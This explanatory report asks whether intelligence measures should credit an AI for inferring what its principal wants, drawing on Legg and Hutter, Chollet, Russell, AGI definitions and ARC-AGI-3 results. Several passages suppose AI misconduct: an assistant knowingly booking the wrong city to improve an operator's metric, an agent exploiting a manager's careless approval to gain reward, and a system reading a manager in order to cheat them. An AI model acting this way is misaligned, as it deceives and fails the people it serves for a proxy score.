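# Should measures of general intelligence include working out what the principal wants?

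## Goals, principals and what a capability score reports

General intelligence, in a person or a machine, is roughly the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers usually measure it in AI systems by giving a system a collection of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. Every task has a goal that somebody had to supply, such as finding a particular number in a mathematics problem or writing code that passes the tests in a programming exercise. Definitions of intelligence also tend to take goals as given. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) adopts Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which leaves open where the goals come from.

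In ordinary use, a system's goals come from people, who say part of what they want and rely on the system to infer the rest. Published measures differ on whether this inference counts as part of intelligence or as something else, such as obedience or safety.

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes goal-directed behaviour as the capacity to "form, understand, and pursue objectives". A benchmark that gives the agent a complete goal mostly tests how well the agent pursues it.

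A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for, such as a lawyer's client. AI developers also use the term. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies it to Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the models, and the users of those products. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but on whose behalf it does not act.

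A principal's stated goal is what their words literally ask for. Their intent is what they want done, including anything the words leave out. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An assistant might carry out a manager's intent because serving the manager is its final goal, or because good service gets it something else it wants, and its behavior would usually look the same either way. (Askell and Carlsmith use "final goals" for the deeper objectives behind a principal's request, which this report treats as part of intent.) The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

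### A flight to Portland

A manager in Chicago writes to an assistant, "Book me a flight to Portland for Thursday." Portland, Oregon and Portland, Maine both fit the stated goal, but the manager has only one in mind and may not have thought of the other. If the manager is due to meet a customer in Maine on Friday morning and the assistant books a flight to Oregon, the booking meets the stated goal but not the intent.

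Perhaps the assistant went ahead without noticing that "Portland" was ambiguous, because it knew of only one Portland or took the first search result.

Or the assistant noticed, looked for evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The manager's calendar showed Friday's appointment with the customer's address, but the manager had flown to Oregon three times that year, and the assistant gave more weight to those trips than to the appointment.

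If the calendar was empty and the evidence was balanced, the assistant could have settled the matter by asking "Oregon or Maine, please?", but it guessed instead.

A last, odder possibility is that the assistant knew the manager meant Maine but booked Oregon anyway. It might have clicked on the wrong line of a list. It might also have chosen Oregon deliberately, for example because a lower fare improved a figure its operator tracks.

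The manager gets the same useless ticket in every case, and a test that scores only the destination gives every assistant a zero. The failures need different fixes, though. Better general knowledge would help the assistant that had heard of only one Portland, but not the one that preferred the cheap fare.

A correct ticket can also mislead, because an assistant that always assumes Oregon will look excellent to managers who always go there. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin illustrate the general problem with an imaginary man named Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. Kevin is actually sorting battered vases from well-kept ones, and the battered ones in this batch happen to be the forgeries, so his perfect record is no evidence that he can detect a forgery.

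A task can be underspecified because it is ambiguous or because it leaves out requirements, and the manager's request is underspecified in both ways. "Portland" has two readings, and the request gives no departure time, budget or return date. A fully specified task would state every requirement that anyone would use to score the result.

### Instruction, intention, preference, interest

"What the principal wants" is ambiguous. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, wrote about what an AI system ought to align with, which is a question about ethics rather than measurement. But that paper's list of candidates is the clearest available account of what a principal's wants might be, and each candidate leads to a different reading of the Portland request.

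The narrowest candidate is the literal instruction. By that standard, the assistant that books Oregon has done nothing wrong, because there is a Portland in Oregon. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against such literalism, and cites an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

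The expressed intention comes next. It is what the speaker meant by the words, and here the manager meant Maine. Gabriel thinks that grasping intentions reliably may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Intentions can also be faulty. If the customer cancelled an hour ago and the manager has not read the message, the manager still intends to fly to Maine but is mistaken in wanting to.

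Revealed preferences are those a person shows through behaviour. The manager's travel history points to Oregon. But behaviour cannot single out one set of preferences, because many different sets would make the same behaviour optimal. It also gives an observer little evidence about situations that seldom arise, such as a first trip to Maine. People also choose things that harm them, or settle for little because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which adopts Gabriel's list, gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

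An informed preference is what the principal would want if they were rational and knew the facts. The manager would want no flight at all if they knew of the cancellation. Observing the principal is not enough to identify an informed preference, because somebody has to correct the preferences the principal actually shows. Gabriel adds Hume's point that full information and instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to a given end) are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others.

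An agent aligned with the manager's interest, or well-being, does what is objectively best for the manager, which might be a video call and a night at home. The last item on Gabriel's list is values, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

The expressed intention is easier to test than anything after it on the list, because the manager can usually confirm it in one sentence. To score an assistant on the manager's interest, the tester would first have to decide what is good for the manager, and the score would then depend partly on the tester's view of what makes a good life. It is therefore best to use "intent" only for the intention, and to treat preferences mainly as evidence about it. Gabriel concedes that the distinction is not clean, since an agent may need a sound grasp of someone's preferences and values to understand what the person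 meant.

Some of what the principal wants will also be hard to find out by asking. Askell and Carlsmith describe "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out the goal. Someone who wants a bug fixed probably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language. The manager would likewise reject a flight with three changes, but has never had a reason to say so. Askell and Carlsmith want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may well want several to choose from, while a user who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content rewritten.

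*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a more radical proposal, which is to give up preferences as the target. It argues that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. Some of this is already familiar in offices, where a company's travel rules bind the assistant whatever the manager has in mind.

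### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries and has a fair chance, while propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. Harding and Sharadin define capability more exactly. On their account, a model has a capability if, under at least some test conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "tries" in a thin sense, so a model is trying to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. One can check this by changing the question. The answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "+" is replaced with "plus". Similarly, if the assistant is trying to serve the manager's intent, moving Friday's appointment to Oregon should change the booking, but writing "reserve" instead of "book" should not.

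The tester first has to decide what counts as success. "A valid ticket to a city called Portland" and "a valid ticket to the city the manager meant" are different success conditions, and the same assistant, behaving the same way, can have the capability under one and lack it under the other. The definition of capability does not specify which one to use. *Position*, a paper calling for AI evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability, argues more generally that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what being capable at the task means.

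There is also a mathematical way to draw the distinction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's level of capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply success rises as $\theta$ passes $b$. The curve only ever goes up, so more capability never hurts. A propensity behaves differently, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. Each task therefore gets a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the chance of success becomes a hill between them:

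$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $A$ scales the top of the hill to 1. One of their examples is a choice among 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A very cautious system takes the certain 10, a reckless one goes for the 500, and both miss the best option. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much, the hill turns back into the ordinary capability curve.

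In the Portland errand, an assistant cannot be too good at working out from a calendar which city the manager means, so that skill looks like a capability. But it can be too ready to ask. Askell and Carlsmith want clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they also list asking more often than a simple task needs among the things that make a model annoying. Readiness to ask therefore looks like a propensity, although judging when a question is worth the interruption looks like a capability.

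Ordinary benchmark scores already reflect some of both capability and propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to pronounce on things one does not know, which is close to what the guessing assistant did. They predicted success on tasks better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities and reports that ultracrepidarianism made a difference on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. A system can lose marks on these benchmarks because it is too eager to answer, even if it reads well.

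### Three views of the measure

On the exclusion view, a capability measure should take the goal as given and leave intent out. The tester writes "Portland, Maine" and scores the booking. The best reason to do this is that everyone then knows what a failure means. If the request omits the city, the score also depends on how clearly the manager writes, how much the calendar reveals, and whether the tester has correctly recorded what the manager wanted. European regulatory practice partly supports this view. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which the European Commission publishes for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists fourteen capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of large-scale risk. "Misalignment with human intent" is the first propensity listed, and the list of capabilities does not mention understanding what a user wants.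 The support is only partial because the lists are open-ended and a model can understand an intent perfectly well and still be misaligned with it.

On the knowledge view, the measure should include forming correct beliefs about intent, but not acting on them. The argument is that the manager's destination is a fact like any other, and inferring it from an appointment and a travel history takes the same kind of reasoning as inferring a fault from the noise an engine makes. A measure of general intelligence that credits one inference needs a reason to ignore the other. This argument is especially natural for anyone who takes human abilities as the yardstick, since people interpret one another's requests all day. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses that yardstick in its taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an artificial general intelligence should match. Measuring only beliefs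 also keeps motive out of the score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. By that standard, an assistant that books the wrong city through an honest mistake is still aligned, while one that knows the right city and deliberately books the other is misaligned. The knowledge view would mark down only the first assistant, because the second had a correct belief about the destination.

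Supporters of the conduct view want the measure to cover both understanding the intent and serving it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes close to this position by defining its subject as the capacity to "identify, reason about, and satisfy" requirements that users expect but never state. One of its examples is the request "Delete old documents to free up space", which implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. An agent that recognises this but deletes those files anyway fails by the paper's definition. The argument for scoring it this way is that principals depend on what an agent does. The manager needed a flight to Maine, and an assistant's correct belief about the destination doesn't help if the ticket is to Oregon.

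## How standard definitions of intelligence supply the goal

Anyone who defines intelligence as success in reaching goals has to explain how an agent learns what its goal is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but they wanted a measure that applies to any system, and many systems do not understand language. Even a dog or a cat, they remark, gets little out of a direct explanation. So they borrowed the animal trainer's method of giving rewards. The agent receives a number, the reward, that indicates how good its present situation is, and its goal is always to collect as much reward as it can.

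### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the agent answers with an action $a$, and the exchange builds up a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward,

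$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways the interaction could go. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. This keeps the sum finite and spares them from deciding how much less a later reward should count than an earlier one.

The agent's universal intelligence is then

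$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu .$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that respect this limit and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. No program can compute $K$ in general, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge.

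The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because the environment, $\mu$, determines which actions earn reward. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that rewards the agent based on the state of the world. They include it in the environment for convenience. In the Portland errand, the goal system would be the manager.

### Does the formula leave intent out?

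Working out what a principal wants can raise an agent's $\Upsilon$, even though the definition looks like the purest form of the exclusion view because the reward is simply given. The sum covers every computable environment, including those in which a simulated manager writes vague messages, keeps a calendar and gives reward for the right ticket. An agent that works out what the manager means will collect more reward there, so its $\Upsilon$ will be higher. Legg and Hutter reason in the same way about John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man produces good Chinese answers by following rules, without understanding a word. They reply that if understanding measurably affects performance, then $\Upsilon$ partly measures understanding.

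In most of the environments in the sum, with or without people, the agent has to find the goal because it starts out not knowing what earns reward. Legg and Hutter had seen the same difficulty in research on animals. If a rat fails a test, it may have been unable to solve the task, or it may never have learned what the task was, and the two "become confounded". They accepted this confounding to keep their measure general. The measure therefore includes goal inference, but an agent's score does not show how well the agent can infer goals.

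Legg and Hutter's measure also gives people very little weight. A manager with customers, habits and a travel history takes a long program to describe. If that program is a million bits longer than the one for a simple guessing game, the game counts $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as much. A tester could avoid this by choosing a reference computer with a manager already built in, so that errands for the manager had short descriptions. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, and one remedy they suggest is to keep that computer simple, which would again give the manager very little weight.

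Feedback matters even more, because an assistant can learn from it what the principal wants. Suppose that a manager orders a hundred flights to "Portland" and always means Portland, Maine. Total reward cannot exceed 1, so each correct ticket earns 0.01. An assistant that reads the manager's calendar gets every ticket right and scores 1. Another assistant tosses a coin for the first ticket, sees from the reward whether it was right, and books the rest accordingly. It scores 0.995 on average. If there is only one flight, with a reward of 1, the second assistant's average drops to 0.5. Reading the calendar then adds 0.5 to the average score, a hundred times as much as the 0.005 it adds over a hundred flights.

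Working for a real principal is usually closer to the single-flight case. Principals seldom grade each action, and they often discover a mistake too late for the assistant to learn from it. Legg and Hutter's framework can partly represent this, because a reward arrives at every step but may be zero until the last one. However, it cannot represent a mistaken reward. Suppose the reward is the manager's thanks, and the manager glances at a confirmation for "Portland, Thursday" and writes "perfect". The assistant that booked Oregon has then achieved its goal, because the framework treats the reward as the goal itself, not just evidence of it. An agent that understood how carelessly the manager reads confirmations could use that knowledge to earn a high reward.

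So an agent gets credit for understanding people when that understanding earns reward, but no credit for serving them beyond that. This is still the exclusion view about what the agent should achieve, though it comes close to the knowledge view about what the agent has to learn to achieve it.

### Chollet's efficiency

In the view of François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, definitions like Legg and Hutter's combine skill at particular tasks with the ability to handle new ones, and AI research had mostly measured the skill. The trouble is that developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified notation,

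$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right].$$

$T$ is a task, and the average runs over all the tasks in some chosen scope. $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to the required skill level, and $P_C$ is its probability. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a solution that works in the test must differ from the simplest one that worked in training. Priors are the part of the solution the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is how much the tester values solving it.

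The tester supplies the goal partly through each task's scoring function, which takes a situation and a response and returns a number. The tester also assigns each task a value, $\omega_T$, which Chollet calls subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, the tester gives high values to tasks that matter to humans and no value to the rest. Chollet declines to model why the system would aim for a high score and assumes that it does.

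Chollet's framework can provide less feedback than Legg and Hutter's. The feedback can be complete, partial, delayed or empty, and Chollet represents a real-world test as a series of situations with empty feedback, which makes the test much more like an errand.

A secretary who has booked a manager's travel for ten years will interpret "Portland" correctly because of what she already knows. Prior knowledge is in the denominator of Chollet's score and therefore lowers it, so a newcomer who works out the same answer from one calendar entry shows more intelligence by this measure. Chollet intends this result because he distinguishes intelligence from skill, but most managers would still prefer the experienced secretary.

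A clarifying question would presumably count as experience. Suppose an assistant has priors of 0.5 and gains 0.25 of experience from reading the calendar. If it misses the clue there and needs an answer worth another 0.25, the denominator (priors plus experience) rises from 0.75 to 1, and the fraction falls by a quarter. The assistant therefore scores lower when it asks for something it could have worked out. But it gets nothing for the task if it never reaches the required skill, so asking a question it really needs still raises its score.

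Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which nobody states the goal at all. A typical task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, an "input" and an "output", and the test-taker has to construct the output for a new input. In one example, the implicit goal is to complete a symmetrical pattern. More than one rule can fit a few examples, and the correct one is the rule that the puzzle's designer had in mind. Chollet allows three attempts at each answer, partly because some tasks may be slightly ambiguous. (ARC-AGI-3, a later version, makes the player discover the goal by exploring.)

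Ordinary intelligence tests have always credited an inference much like the one about Portland, which is a point in favour of the knowledge view. Legg and Hutter give the example of a series that begins 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. An examinee who answers 58 has not broken any stated rule, but the examiner marks the answer wrong because a sensible person would have seen that 10 was intended.

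The two inferences do differ, because simplicity is enough to pick out 10, but Maine is no simpler than Oregon, so the assistant needs evidence about a particular person. Chollet deliberately kept that kind of evidence out of ARC. He wanted to compare humans and machines fairly, so the tasks use no language and assume only what humans supposedly know from birth, such as that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. Someone could therefore excel at ARC without knowing what managers usually mean.

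Chollet accepts a score on a fixed task as a good measure when people want the system to do only that task, as they first described it. He mentions personal assistants among the systems that increasingly need more flexibility.

### Russell's standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the "standard model" used throughout AI, in which people put an objective into a machine and the machine finds a way to achieve it. On this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives. Control theory, statistics and economics also minimise or maximise a quantity that comes from outside the machinery.

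The model works only if people can state their objectives completely and correctly, and Russell thinks that they can't. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Leaving something out has worse results when the machine is more capable. Russell would rather have machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. They would start out uncertain about those objectives and learn about them from human behaviour, an idea that researchers have formalised as "assistance games".

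Russell's argument gives the conduct view less support than it may seem to, because he calls machines that achieve their own objectives "intelligent" and machines that achieve ours "beneficial". Whoever granted Midas's wish was competent, even though the result wasn't what Midas wanted. One can therefore accept Russell's whole criticism of AI research without changing the definition of intelligence, and still require more than intelligence from the machines one builds.

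The proposal does change what such a test would measure. If a machine's objective is to satisfy preferences it does not yet know, finding out what they are is part of achieving that objective, and so counts as intelligence even under the standard model. The important difference is that a machine in Legg and Hutter's framework observes its reward, while this one sees only what people say and do, and has to treat all of it as evidence of what they want. The assistant should then treat the manager's careless "perfect" as a reason to think the ticket was right, and weigh it against the customer's address in the calendar.

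### Working definitions of AGI

Practical definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly compare machines with people instead of using formulas like these. They vary a good deal in whether they compare how well each understands a request.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from a well-known version of the theory, including short-term memory, reading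 and writing, and smell, but not understanding other people. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and arranged the rest into ten components, each worth 10 per cent of an overall score. They reported scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5.

A question about somebody's intentions could come up under reasoning or general knowledge, but no component is specifically about people, and the method strongly favours the exclusion view. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their tests from ones that psychologists give to humans, where the examiner normally explains the task first so that a low score reflects ability and not a misunderstanding. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, points out that the Hendrycks definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether prompted performance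 is enough. If prompted performance is enough, a skilled tester can supply a complete goal every time.

The omission does little harm when the examinees are human. Nearly any adult who can sit a reasoning test can also run an errand, so a psychologist doesn't need to check. Legg and Hutter warned long ago that assumptions of this kind fail for machines. A program could get a respectable IQ score from a collection of special-purpose tricks and be "next to useless" outside the test. The more closely a test for machines copies a test for humans, the more it relies on the test-taker being otherwise like a human.

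In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) come much nearer to the knowledge view. They reviewed nine earlier definitions, drew six principles from them and proposed a scale of performance. A "competent" AGI, for example, would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They list the ability to "know when to ask for clarification or assistance from a human" among the "key prerequisites" for generality, and class it as metacognitive, meaning that it involves monitoring one's own thinking. They also want any AGI benchmark to include tasks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

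Their explanation fits asking for assistance better than asking for clarification. They write that knowing when to ask for help includes being aware of one's own limits and being able to predict how well one will do. But an assistant might know exactly how good it is at booking flights and still not notice that there are two Portlands. Noticing that requires thinking about the request and the person who made it, so this ability probably fits better under theory of mind.

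Morris and colleagues justify both items partly by saying that alignment requires them. I think the items are still skills and so fit a scale of capability, though a critic could object that they bring alignment into it. Another of the paper's principles is to assess potential rather than deployment, so a system needs to show that it *can* tell when to ask. A separate scale of autonomy covers whether anyone lets the system act alone, and Morris and colleagues expect it to act in an aligned way without constant oversight only at the top level of that scale.

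Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert", at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They add that in practice it might only be "competent", because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. The program's rating therefore depends on who supplies the goal. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance, which is hard to reconcile with their own principle that potential is enough.

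Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the most detailed inventory, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties and propose to test AI systems and a broad sample of adults on the same tasks. Each system gets a profile across the faculties, so a weakness with people would not disappear into an average. The parts of the Portland errand end up in several different places:

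| Part of the errand | Where the taxonomy puts it |
|---|---|
| Working out that the manager means Maine | Theory of mind, under social cognition |
| Judging how likely that guess is to be right | Confidence calibration, under metacognition |
| Turning a vague request into a definite problem | Understanding and representing the problem, under problem solving |
| Keeping the Friday meeting in view while comparing fares | Goal setting and maintenance, under executive functions |
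| Deciding whether to ask | No entry of its own |
| Preferring the right city to a cheaper fare | Propensities, outside the taxonomy |

The missing entry is surprising, because Morris and Legg co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and the earlier one treated knowing when to ask as a prerequisite. The ability could draw on calibration, theory of mind and planning. But a system might be good at all three and still bad at combining them, so testing for the ability directly would be safer.

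Burnell and colleagues explicitly separate ability from propensity. They consider a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values important, but leave them to other evaluations. Their list of social skills reflects this separation, because it includes deception and persuasion alongside cooperation. A system that reads the manager perfectly in order to cheat them would do well on social cognition. This is the knowledge view, or something slightly wider, since "social skills" covers the ability to act on social norms as well as to recognise them.

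Human baselines also help with a common worry about the knowledge view, that a vague request makes the score depend on how badly the tester writes. Humans and machines get the same instructions, so if the request is hopeless, the humans will fail too, and the failure won't count against the machine. If most of the humans realise that the manager means Maine, the request was clear enough. Useful tests of this kind were still scarce in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues listed social cognition and metacognition among the areas with large gaps.

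OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not mention goals, but paid work normally has a client or an employer. An architect who understands what the client wants but builds something else has not outperformed other architects. Read this way, the definition implies the conduct view, because performance depends on the finished job, which requires both understanding what the client wants and being willing to do it. A "highly autonomous" system can still ask questions, as good human professionals often do.

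But producing economic value can differ from doing what a principal intends. Morris and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million within several months. Because the goal is a single number, the AI has nothing to infer, so this economic measure follows the exclusion view. Morris and colleagues worry that aiming only at profit could introduce alignment risks. They also object that the charter's definition seems to require deployment. A system able to do a job might never be used for it, for legal or social reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

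### Forming the problem

These disagreements rest on an older one about where a problem begins. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, addressed it in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He held that a well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. An architect who sets out to design a house has neither. Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that most problems in the world are ill-structured until somebody prepares them for solving, and that much of the effort goes into this preparation.

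If Simon is right, whoever writes a fully specified benchmark task has already done some of the work the benchmark is supposed to measure. Changing "Portland" to "Portland, Maine" takes little work, but turning "our customers seem unhappy" into something a programmer can fix may be most of the job. The same idea still appears in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy, where problem solving starts with understanding and representing the problem.

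One reply is that a measure needs a fixed target. Chollet dismissed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, because it relies on "unreliable human judges" with no clear definition of what they are judging. A manager who decides what counts as a good booking only after it is made would be no more reliable, since two assistants could book the same seat on the same flight and get different marks depending on the manager's mood.

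This is a good argument against letting the principal improvise the score, but it supports the exclusion view less than it seems to. The target has to stay fixed and the tester has to know it, but the system doesn't have to know it. In ARC, the correct grid exists before anyone sees the puzzle. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the rule that assigns reward is part of the environment from the start, and the agent has to discover it. A tester can likewise record what the principal wanted, "Maine", as the reference answer and show the assistant only the manager's message and calendar.

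As a harder case, Simon quoted an account of how the British Admiralty designed a warship. The naval staff began by describing in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they would like, and the designers came back with provisional plans and estimates of size and cost. The two groups worked out the specification through this exchange. Even a clever designer could not have inferred the staff's complete intent at the beginning, because the staff could not know how much armour they wanted until they knew how much speed they would lose by adding it.

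Even a manager who wants a flight booked, and certainly has a city in mind, may have no opinion about leaving at six in the morning until the assistant mentions that every later flight costs 400 dollars more. A reference answer that gave only a departure time would be partly made up. The tester could still decide in advance how much more the manager would pay to leave later, and score the booking against that.

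## Finding an unstated goal by exploration

Chollet's original ARC puzzles don't state the goal but show solved examples. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, which has no examples either. It is a collection of small computer games without instructions, and the player has to play to find out what counts as winning.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation describes the design in a technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the game shows a new picture. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers use no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They keep the games' longer names secret, because a name could reveal the goal.

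LS20, a public game, appears in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in unfamiliar environments. The player has to carry a symbol, change it until it matches a target, and reach the goal before running out of energy. Each refuelling station works only once. Players learn all of this by trying things. The first level of every game is deliberately easy, and someone pressing keys at random would win LS20's first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

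The Foundation wants the games to test four components of "agentic intelligence": exploration (acting to get information), modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting, and planning and execution. It defines goal-setting as the ability to "identify interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", and mentions the agent's "own intrinsic drive". "Goal-finding" would be a better name, because each game has one win condition and a player that pursued a different goal would score zero. The models get one instruction, which includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They know that they should win, but not what counts as winning.

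### Scoring by number of actions

Most of the score depends on how few actions a player needs. The Foundation has ten members of the public try each game, ranks those who finish a given level by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person as the human baseline. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

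Suppose that the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40. The ratio is 0.5, and its square is 0.25, so the agent gets a quarter of the marks for taking twice as long. An agent that needed only 10 actions would have a ratio of 2, which the formula cuts to 1.15, for a score of about 1.32. (The paper's prose gives the highest possible level score as 115 per cent, which does not match its own formula.)

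Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, so the fourth level of a five-level game is worth 4/15 of the total. If our agent scored 0.25 there and matched the baseline everywhere else, its score for the game would be

$$\frac{1+2+3+(4\times 0.25)+5}{15} = 0.8 .$$

An agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing others quickly. If it completes only the first four of five levels, it gets at most 10/15 for the game. The final score is the average over all the games.

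Only moves count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. But the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. If the median is 20, the limit is 100 moves, and an agent that was about to work out the goal when it was stopped scores zero, the same as an agent that had no idea what the goal was.

According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans score 100 per cent, but this means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

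### From below 1 per cent to 100

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, the highest of the four leading models the Foundation listed. The other three scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores.

From September onwards the scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and exchanges with the user. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, and used fewer actions than the median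 human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same kind of gap for newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize lists it at 97.72 per cent, evidently with an adapter, and confirms the 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the harness.

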